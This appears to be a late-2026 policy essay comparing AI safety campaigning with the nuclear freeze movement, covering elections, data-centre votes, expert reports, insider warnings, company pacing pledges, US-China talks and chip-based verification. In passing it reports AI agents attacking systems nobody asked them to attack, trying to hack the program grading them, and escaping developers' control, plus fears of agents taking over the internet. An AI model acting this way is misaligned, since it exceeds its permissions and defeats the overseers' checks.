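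Hashim's view seems the safest. Support for rules on AI crossed party lines. According to Hashim and Irwin, even Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. When both candidates in a race promise to do something about AI, voters can care a great deal about the issue without it affecting their choice. A better test would be whether candidates who emphasised AI outperformed others in their party in similar districts.

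The election may matter more for what Congress does next. Hashim reports that Democrats have repeatedly signalled that AI is a top priority, and that some mentioned it in their victory speeches. Representative Lori Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party can't wait until 2028. Hashim predicts a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. The Democrats might need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but they would also need Trump's signature. There is reason not to count on such a law, since the House elected in November 1982 passed the nuclear freeze resolution and then voted money for the MX missile.

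### Data centres

Voters had their most direct influence on data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI. In May 2026 people protested at the Utah State Capitol against the construction of one. In November, by Gage's count, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

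These votes drew on motives that the extinction campaigners mostly lacked. People near a proposed site worry about their water and electricity bills, and conservatives and progressives often agree on the issue. Residents can also go to a meeting where someone has the power to refuse a permit, whereas no town that voted for the nuclear freeze in 1982 could make two national governments negotiate.

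Investors took the opposition seriously. After the election, Goldman Sachs told clients to expect short-term construction halts that could affect about 45% of planned American capacity growth. Irwin and colleagues report that technology shares fell sharply that week because investors feared that construction would slow.

It is less clear how much this restrains AI itself. The 45% is a bank's forecast of temporary delays, and a company that one county turns away can try another or build abroad. Suburban opposition to the Sentinel missile sites in 1969 similarly moved the missiles without ending the programme. A shortage of computing power would also slow both useful and dangerous systems, and companies could respond by giving their most advanced models a larger share of what they have.

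### Results by kind of outcome

The five kinds of nuclear restraint have rough equivalents for AI. The last column of the table is a judgement, because nobody has yet had access to officials' private papers.

| Outcome | Position in early December 2026 | Likely contribution of public campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | Some senators and candidates want superintelligence banned; Trump calls AI a race to win | Some |
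| International talks | Members of Congress have asked Trump to negotiate limits with China | Little sign of any |
| Delays | Local votes against data centres, with more halts expected | Large |
| Law | No federal ban or pause; some action by states | Small so far |
| Limits on development | No known case of a campaign stopping an advanced model | None visible |

Politicians did begin to speak differently about AI. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and wanted superintelligence banned. But such language became common while the protests were still tiny, after the insiders' warnings and a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. Public opinion probably made it safe for candidates to repeat the warnings, but the marches were too small to have frightened many of them.

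California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Fortune links the order and other governors' plans to the coming presidential campaign, which suggests the governors were responding to what voters wanted more than to any organised movement.

Congress will provide a better test in 2027. Jeffrey Knopf's work on nuclear arms control suggests looking for politicians who act because they fear losing votes, as Reagan's staff did in 1982. Hashim already thinks members of Congress will fear the AI industry's money less after the industry's defeats in November. It would be stronger evidence if members who opposed regulation before the election kept their seats and then voted for it.

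## What experts and insiders on AI have achieved

Experts were warning governments about advanced AI well before protesters marched against it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. No company stopped, and Musk set up an AI company of his own that month. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the dangers of such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

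Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In October 2025 a third statement called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that companies could do so safely. Bengio signed it, but the three company heads signed only the second of the three statements, which did not call on them to do anything specific.

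### From expert reports to law

Governments were quicker to ask for expert advice than to act on it. After a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts worked on the February 2026 edition, which summarises the evidence and deliberately recommends no policies.

| Measure | What experts contributed | What became binding |
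|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Wrote it | Nothing |
| British and American testing institutes, from 2023 | Test new models, often before release | Nothing; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| President Biden's order on AI, 2023 | The idea of using computing power to identify the riskiest models | A duty to report safety tests, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
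| EU AI Act, 2024 | Led the drafting of a detailed code for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | A panel's recommendations | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Public support from Bengio and others | Similar duties, from 2027 |

The testing institutes gave governments technical staff of their own, some of them from the AI companies. They check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither can block a release. Both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, as their governments turned towards security and economic competition. By August 2026, however, the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, as Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing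 or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

Expert disagreement helped to shape California's law, SB 53. In 2024 the legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required large developers to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Bengio supported it, but Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li and two other academics to lead a panel on what to do instead. The panel recommended more openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 contains all of these but has no shutdown requirement.

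Experts had more direct influence on the wording in Europe, because the AI Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent specialists, including Bengio, led the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. A company can refuse to sign the code but must then show another way that it meets the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale. But neither the Act nor the state laws limit how capable a model may be, or how fast a company may improve it.

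### The warnings of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 many people inside the companies wanted governments to be able to set such limits. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, by Stan (2026), reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint letter. The final version, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for a slowdown.

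On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he objected to unsafe practices and thought people were underestimating the technology. By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), had replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger put the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. His estimate was a personal judgement, since there is no record of similar events from which to calculate the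 risk.

On 9 September Coxon gave an interview to Axios, which Mills (2026) published as *Scoop*. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares to leave the company. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. The next day, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. The true number was probably lower, because social media companies usually count views rather than individual people.

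That week OpenAI published a long statement supporting compulsory national safety rules and common measures of progress. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would work towards international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) dates the statement to a few days before Amodei's essay.

According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the start of the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them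 to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
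3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed support within hours. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that by 16 September Altman had promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and had said it need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

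Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei's stated reasons were the acceleration and the OpenAI incident, and the phrase "pacing the frontier" came from the July letter. In July, Hassabis had also proposed a body to test the leading models, and other AI leaders had endorsed it. Coxon's main contribution was probably to make millions of people aware of an argument that insiders were already having.

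On 29 September six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms amounted to telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

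### What the companies have slowed

Several company heads endorsed slower development in September, but few said what their own company would stop doing. The last column below is based mostly on the companies' own statements.

| Company | Its head's view of a slowdown | Commitment | Reported slowing by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For | Outside evaluators; a 14-day wait before new models help to build better ones | Put off training its next model; paused general release of new frontier models |
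| OpenAI | For | Outside evaluators | Says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September |
| Google DeepMind | For | White House accord | None known |
| Musk's SpaceXAI | For | White House accord | None known |
| Meta | Against | White House accord | None known |

Anthropic's measures are the best documented. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to at least January. It used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and Parekh writes that over 100 more are following. The outside evaluators it committed to have started work.

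Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any future model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much difference this would make. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Moving the pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The 60-to-90-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. These are medians of very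 wide ranges, and the model's designers want a much longer slowdown. Still, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic's measures would add far less time than that.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared the AI industry to a car going 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After reading the details, he decided the offered slowdown was much smaller and changed the 50 to 85.

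OpenAI's pause is harder to assess. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that it came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They named no outside body that had verified the pause. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its newly pretrained models predict text, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A pause of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed in such a trend, so the figures are not evidence for or against OpenAI's claim.

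Pachocki hopes that companies can use this measure, called perplexity, to agree on a point at which they will all stop until they can monitor their systems better. Kaplan replied on 4 December that each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. A limit on pretraining could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. So people who agree on the need to slow down still disagree about what to measure.

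### Neither experts nor protesters

Coxon had an expert's technical knowledge, but he got his audience by giving up his access. He posted a warning that millions of people read, rather than testifying to a committee or advising a minister. Hubinger's reply made the warning more believable because Hubinger still worked at the company. Part of the warnings' effect therefore came from public attention that no movement had organised.

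Employees also have a form of influence that outside advisers and marchers lack, because AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few did so, the other companies nearly always became more interested in those practices. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but OpenAI's employees showed similar influence when Brockman withdrew a political donation they had objected to.

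This makes September difficult to use as evidence for either expert advocacy or mass protest. The insiders' knowledge made the warning credible, the size of the audience made it hard for company heads to ignore, and the industry's need for staff gave them another reason to respond.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before the insiders' warnings. They held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that July that such talks would help the United States learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

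The next step came through trade diplomacy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that negotiators had discussed AI during economic consultations. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

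When Xi's state visit ended a few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their texts differ slightly. The White House text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will be "by November". The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "AI Dialogue" and says "in November".

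The agreement was modest. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither side had explained what would count as an incident or what it would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

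Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If both governments keep to the agreement, it would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only Bessent's account, from a television interview, and mentions no way of checking compliance. The same week, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

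It isn't clear whether the two governments held a session of the dialogue in November. Neither seems to have announced one by early December, and a conversation between the presidents at a summit is not the regular exchange they had promised. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

There is little evidence that experts or insiders prompted any of this. The July letter asked Washington to support international work, but Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk. Bessent promoted the incident channel while AI systems were breaking into outside computers, so his officials had a strong reason of their own to want one. Insiders' warnings may have added urgency. To say more, historians would need the two governments' records.

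### Scientists' own talks

Western and Chinese scientists have also met without their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, were among those who agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They noted in their statement that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to prevent nuclear war.

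These talks went further than the official ones by dealing directly with self-improvement. Amodei has since proposed that governments agree on a speed limit for it, though he considers this harder than agreeing on a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. But the scientists could not commit anyone to their red lines, and American companies now use AI every day to improve AI, with people supervising.

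A separate group from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began discussing military AI in 2019. The official statements on human control resemble its members' earlier proposals, which suggests some influence but doesn't prove it, since generals in both countries also want to keep control of their weapons.

Pugwash did the same kind of work for decades before it had a receptive leader in Moscow. Yao has some standing with Xi, who wrote to him in 2024 to praise his teaching and research. But nobody has yet traced a Chinese decision to these talks the way historians can trace the Soviet seismic stations to Velikhov. The scientists have also not run a joint experiment to show that either country could verify limits on the other's AI.

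### Leaving or staying

Many of the people asking for a slower pace own shares in companies that might benefit from one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, making a profit and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules written at that point could protect its lead. Amodei had promised that coordinated pacing would not deprive companies of their "commercial advantage", although few of them would accept a plan that did. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the 14-day wait, so investors evidently did not expect the wait to harm the company much.

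This is a good reason to distrust the details of companies' proposals, such as a 14-day wait when Amodei recommends at least 60 days, but a weaker reason to dismiss the warnings. Coxon gave up his shares, and Bengio, who works outside the companies, wants them to do considerably more than their leaders have offered.

On 8 October Bengio went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that safety researchers who stay help make the products good enough to sell, and that their presence reassures customers, politicians and other recruits. If enough of them left, companies would find it harder to claim to be careful. Those who leave can also speak without asking an employer for permission.

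Amodei's case for staying is that several companies will build powerful AI anyway, so it matters how they do it. In the second essay he argues that a careful company in the lead can publish safety methods, attract good people and make its rivals copy its practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and pulling its rivals along. He notes that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example on safety without being in the lead.

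The events of September partly support both sides. Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than the letter from over 1,100 employees who had stayed. But Hubinger confirmed the warning from inside, and only people inside could carry out the measures that followed, including the security repairs and the delayed training run. A researcher with real authority over what a company trains or releases probably does more good by staying, as long as the company lets them speak publicly and sometimes accepts their advice to wait. Bengio's advice is more persuasive for those who mainly improve the next model or make the company look safe.

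## How far the nuclear comparison fits AI

Supporters and opponents of a halt to AI development both cite the nuclear freeze. In "Freeze AI!", Lovely argues that stopping the race between AI companies "doesn't require us to reinvent the wheel", because Randall Forsberg and her allies had already found a method. Their demand was simple, ambitious and binding on both superpowers, and they looked for support well outside the peace movement. Retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labour unions and people who wanted a balanced budget campaigned together.

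Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, rejects the freeze movement as a model for AI. He cites the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". According to a review of his work in Partisan Review (1986), Krauthammer considered the freeze a sentiment rather than a plan, and thought it would weaken deterrence, delay arms control and remove the leverage that might bring about real cuts.

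Krauthammer had a point about the freeze proposal, which would have left NATO with no missiles to trade for the SS-20s. Other writers of the time found it vague. Time's *Freeze No, Deployment Yes* described hundreds of freeze plans with a single message, "enough is enough", and an essay in The New York Review of Books called the demand "less a procedural proposal than a metaphor". The freeze never took effect, but the campaign influenced Reagan's language and the timing of START. Krauthammer and Lovely could both be right, since Krauthammer was criticising the proposal and Lovely is mostly praising the campaign.

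Krauthammer's argument about leverage applies more strongly to the national freeze that students demanded in October 2026. If the United States stopped alone, it would give up its lead in AI without any promise from China.

Social Change Lab, which researches protest, takes a view closer to Lovely's. Transformer reported the group's finding that most AI advocacy was "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The group's report, *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), also says that civic groups working on AI safety received less than 0.1% of global AI funding.

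### Seven conditions

| Condition | Nuclear weapons in the 1980s | AI in late 2026 | Difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Protest, especially by employees and customers |
| Parties to an agreement | Two governments | At least two governments, several companies and the countries that host their chips | Experts |
| Checking compliance | Missiles, test sites and other physical targets | Chips and data centres, but also software that anyone can copy | Experts |
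| Visible harm | Hiroshima and fallout | Data centres and lost jobs; extinction is still hypothetical | Protest about local harms |
| Everyday benefits | Almost none | Many people use it daily | Experts |
| Agreement among experts | Strong on the danger, weak on policy | Weak on both | Neither |
| Time available | Over seven years from Forsberg's "Call" to the INF Treaty | Unknown, possibly much less | Neither |

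Private ownership gives protesters targets that the freeze campaign lacked, because an AI company depends on its customers, staff and investors. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab recalls that protests by Google's workers led the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI and drones in warfare. But a company that gives way may lose the work to a rival. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that even if countries overcame their military competition over AI, economic competition would keep driving development. Giving up advanced AI may reduce a country's income, whereas stopping the production of nuclear missiles saved money.

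Only the United States and the Soviet Union had to sign the INF Treaty, although Washington also had to satisfy its allies. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, monitoring AI would require help from other states that host chips, cloud services and training capacity. Diplomats and technical advisers can talk to all of these states, but protesters in London and San Francisco have little influence over the Chinese government, and no Chinese leader has courted Western protesters as Gorbachev did.

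Neither a nuclear war between superpowers nor extinction by AI has ever happened, but people in the 1980s had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered the fear of fallout in milk. There are no comparable images for AI. Social Change Lab argued in an essay that movements often form around a shocking event and that AI had not yet had one. The attacks by AI agents on outside computers in 2026 may be the closest to such an event so far, but the marches stayed small.

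People can see and hear data centres, though. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good), counts more than 800 community groups in 49 American states organising against them. It also cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near their community.

Everyday use makes AI harder to campaign against. Lovely notes that ChatGPT spread faster than any earlier consumer software, and Social Change Lab thought people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". Polls suggest this has changed, but someone can dislike the industry and still rely on its products. Such a person can't tell from the slogan "Freeze AI" whether they would lose the tools they already have. Specialists can write a rule that stops companies from training more powerful systems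 but leaves existing ones running.

Arms-control specialists in the 1980s disagreed about deterrence and verification, but hardly any doubted that a full nuclear war would be a catastrophe, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is likely at all. Matthijs Maas, in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), concludes from the nuclear record that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. AI researchers will find this harder while they disagree about the danger, and politicians can pick the experts they prefer, as Eisenhower and Reagan did. The disagreement doesn't help protesters either, because their opponents can quote a computer scientist who thinks the danger is imaginary.

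Lack of time may be the worst problem for everyone. Joseph Miller, head of PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer that he takes hope from the campaign against slavery. But Parliament banned the slave trade twenty years after the main campaign committee was founded, and full abolition took about three more decades. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. If he is even roughly right, a movement that needs ten years to succeed or a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late, though slower AI progress would give both a chance.

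### Checking compliance

Under Forsberg's freeze, any nuclear test or new missile would have been a breach. An AI freeze would have no equally simple sign of a breach, because the chips that train a more powerful model can also run a chatbot or forecast the weather. Nuclear facilities had civilian uses too, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that inspectors had physical buildings and materials to track.

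Many proposals therefore start with the chips. Developers train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. A scheme to limit training might work roughly like this:

1. Manufacturers register every advanced chip, so that governments know how many exist and who bought them.
2. Owners declare where their chips are, and inspectors visit data centres to count them.
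3. Governments agree on the most computation that anyone may use to train a model.
4. Inspectors check what the chips have been doing, without copying a company's model or reading its customers' data.

Counting chips resembles work that nuclear inspectors already do, but checking how a company has used those chips is much harder. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and argues that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that governments "successfully managed" in nuclear arms control.

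The preparations matter because chips are only partly like uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarship, notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. A company can also release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and anyone can then copy them. The superpowers could destroy a missile in front of inspectors and know that it was gone, but nobody could do this with a model once thousands of people had copies. An agreement would therefore have to take effect before anyone built the dangerous system.

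Other treaties may fit AI better in some respects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on the ban on chemical weapons, which also has to deal with materials with peaceful uses. Its inspectorate classifies chemicals by risk, monitors ingredients as well as weapons, and can make challenge inspections of suspicious sites. For AI, chips would take the place of the ingredients. The 2025 review describes "NPT+", an adaptation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would limit how many countries have the most advanced AI, set rules for using it and share the benefits with other countries.

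The National Institute for Public Policy argues that this approach rests on a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability, not a weapon that governments can count and cap, and countries compete over the inputs to it. It also expects China, which trails in models and hardware, to gain from any agreement that slows everyone else. The first objection is a good one against counting AI systems but weaker against counting chips, which are one of those inputs. A bigger difficulty is that negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit on computation, because developers would learn to get more out of the same chips and a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year.

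Reliable inspection would not guarantee an agreement either. According to the War on the Rocks analysis, both rivals gain from monitoring if the emergency preparations that secrecy might provoke would do more harm than secrecy does good. But if a large lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, the leading country would have no reason to let its rival monitor it.

Public pressure could help here. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* argues that the United States and China cannot trust each other's promises until someone builds the technology to check them, and it credits nuclear non-proliferation largely to such technology. But after the seismic stations in Kazakhstan weakened one of the main objections to a test ban, Congress took another six years to vote for a halt to American nuclear tests.

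Popular support without an agreed method of control can also collapse quickly. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. They also found that public opinion could favour cooperation but was poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Campaigners who persuade politicians to endorse an international AI pause could likewise lose that support once countries have to admit inspectors.

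### The case against a mass movement

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the most careful argument that popular campaigning would do more harm than good. Leicht thinks people join a movement because of a specific demand and often see any change to it as betrayal. AI policy has to change often because the technology does. He argues that if campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations for training a model, the demand would already be unworkable.

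Leicht also doubts that supporters could tell whether they were winning. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. If a company stopped releasing its best models and used them only internally, campaigners might celebrate a change that had made things worse. He expects a movement in this position to drift towards more popular causes, such as hostility to big corporations.

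Leicht is just as worried about losing the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. If donors had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as artificial. Protesters' mistakes could also discredit experts who had nothing to do with them. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help more moderate ones, but only when the public can tell them apart, which is difficult if the same donors pay for both. He prefers narrowly focused groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned on child sexual abuse material.

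Other critics expect public anger to produce bad laws. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* warns of blunt restrictions, citing Dublin, where worries about electricity led to an attempt to stop new data-centre connections for several years. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports mass pressure but criticises a recent British AI bill for its loose, emotive definitions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* says a drastic pause would be as politically unsustainable as having almost no federal regulation.

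Supporters of the nuclear freeze also lobbied against the MX missile, and peace campaigners later pressed for a test ban, so a movement can change its demands and survive. Jeffrey Knopf found that protesters had much more influence on whether the United States negotiated than on the terms of the treaties. A movement that mainly forces politicians to deal with AI has less need to keep up with every technical change, as long as officials get good advice when they write the law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes this division of labour for AI.

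Alex McCoy, who builds support from the left for the campaign group Humans First, gives a more practical reply in Transformer. He says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the constituencies that have organised will shape the result. Relying on experts has also produced fragile gains. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and European lawmakers have delayed and trimmed important parts of the AI Act. Leicht himself conceded to Transformer that insiders are poor at explaining the risks to everyone else and said, "I don't have a solution to it." But in March 2026 he called pausing AI, the campaigners' main demand, "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*.

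His warning that other causes would take over looks fairly accurate after a year in which voters' clearest victories were over data centres. His warning about artificial support looks weaker, because candidates from both parties still promised AI rules in the midterms even though Anthropic openly paid for much of the campaign for them.

Many people on both sides of this argument fear that AI safety will become one party's cause, as climate policy did in the United States. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. The statements made opinion less polarised, because the pessimistic one had more effect on people who started out positive,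 and the optimistic one on people who started out negative.

The same experiment also found, discouragingly for organisers, that optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign a petition by about three percentage points. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only about 3% signed. The politicians were fictitious and the statements concerned the economy, so the results may not hold now that real parties are arguing about superintelligence.

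### One demand or many

The freeze coalition united very different members behind one demand. AI campaigners disagree about whether they can do the same. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups argue about a great deal but agree on slowing and reversing global warming. She was unsure whether groups concerned with AI could ever find a similar shared goal, though she thought regular meetings might help.

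Tests of campaign messages suggest that warning of extinction alone will not draw large numbers of people to protests. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition. The lab was not neutral, since it wanted evidence that campaigners could use immediately, according to its Manifund project page, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, but random assignment makes the ranking hard to dismiss. The index doesn't measure how many more people each message would bring to a protest.

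Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that those about existential risk were the least effective. Messages about jobs and children did best. They argue that broad support for AI rules has little influence as long as voters rank the issue low, because officials and industry then decide policy. Everyday worries could lead voters to rank it higher.

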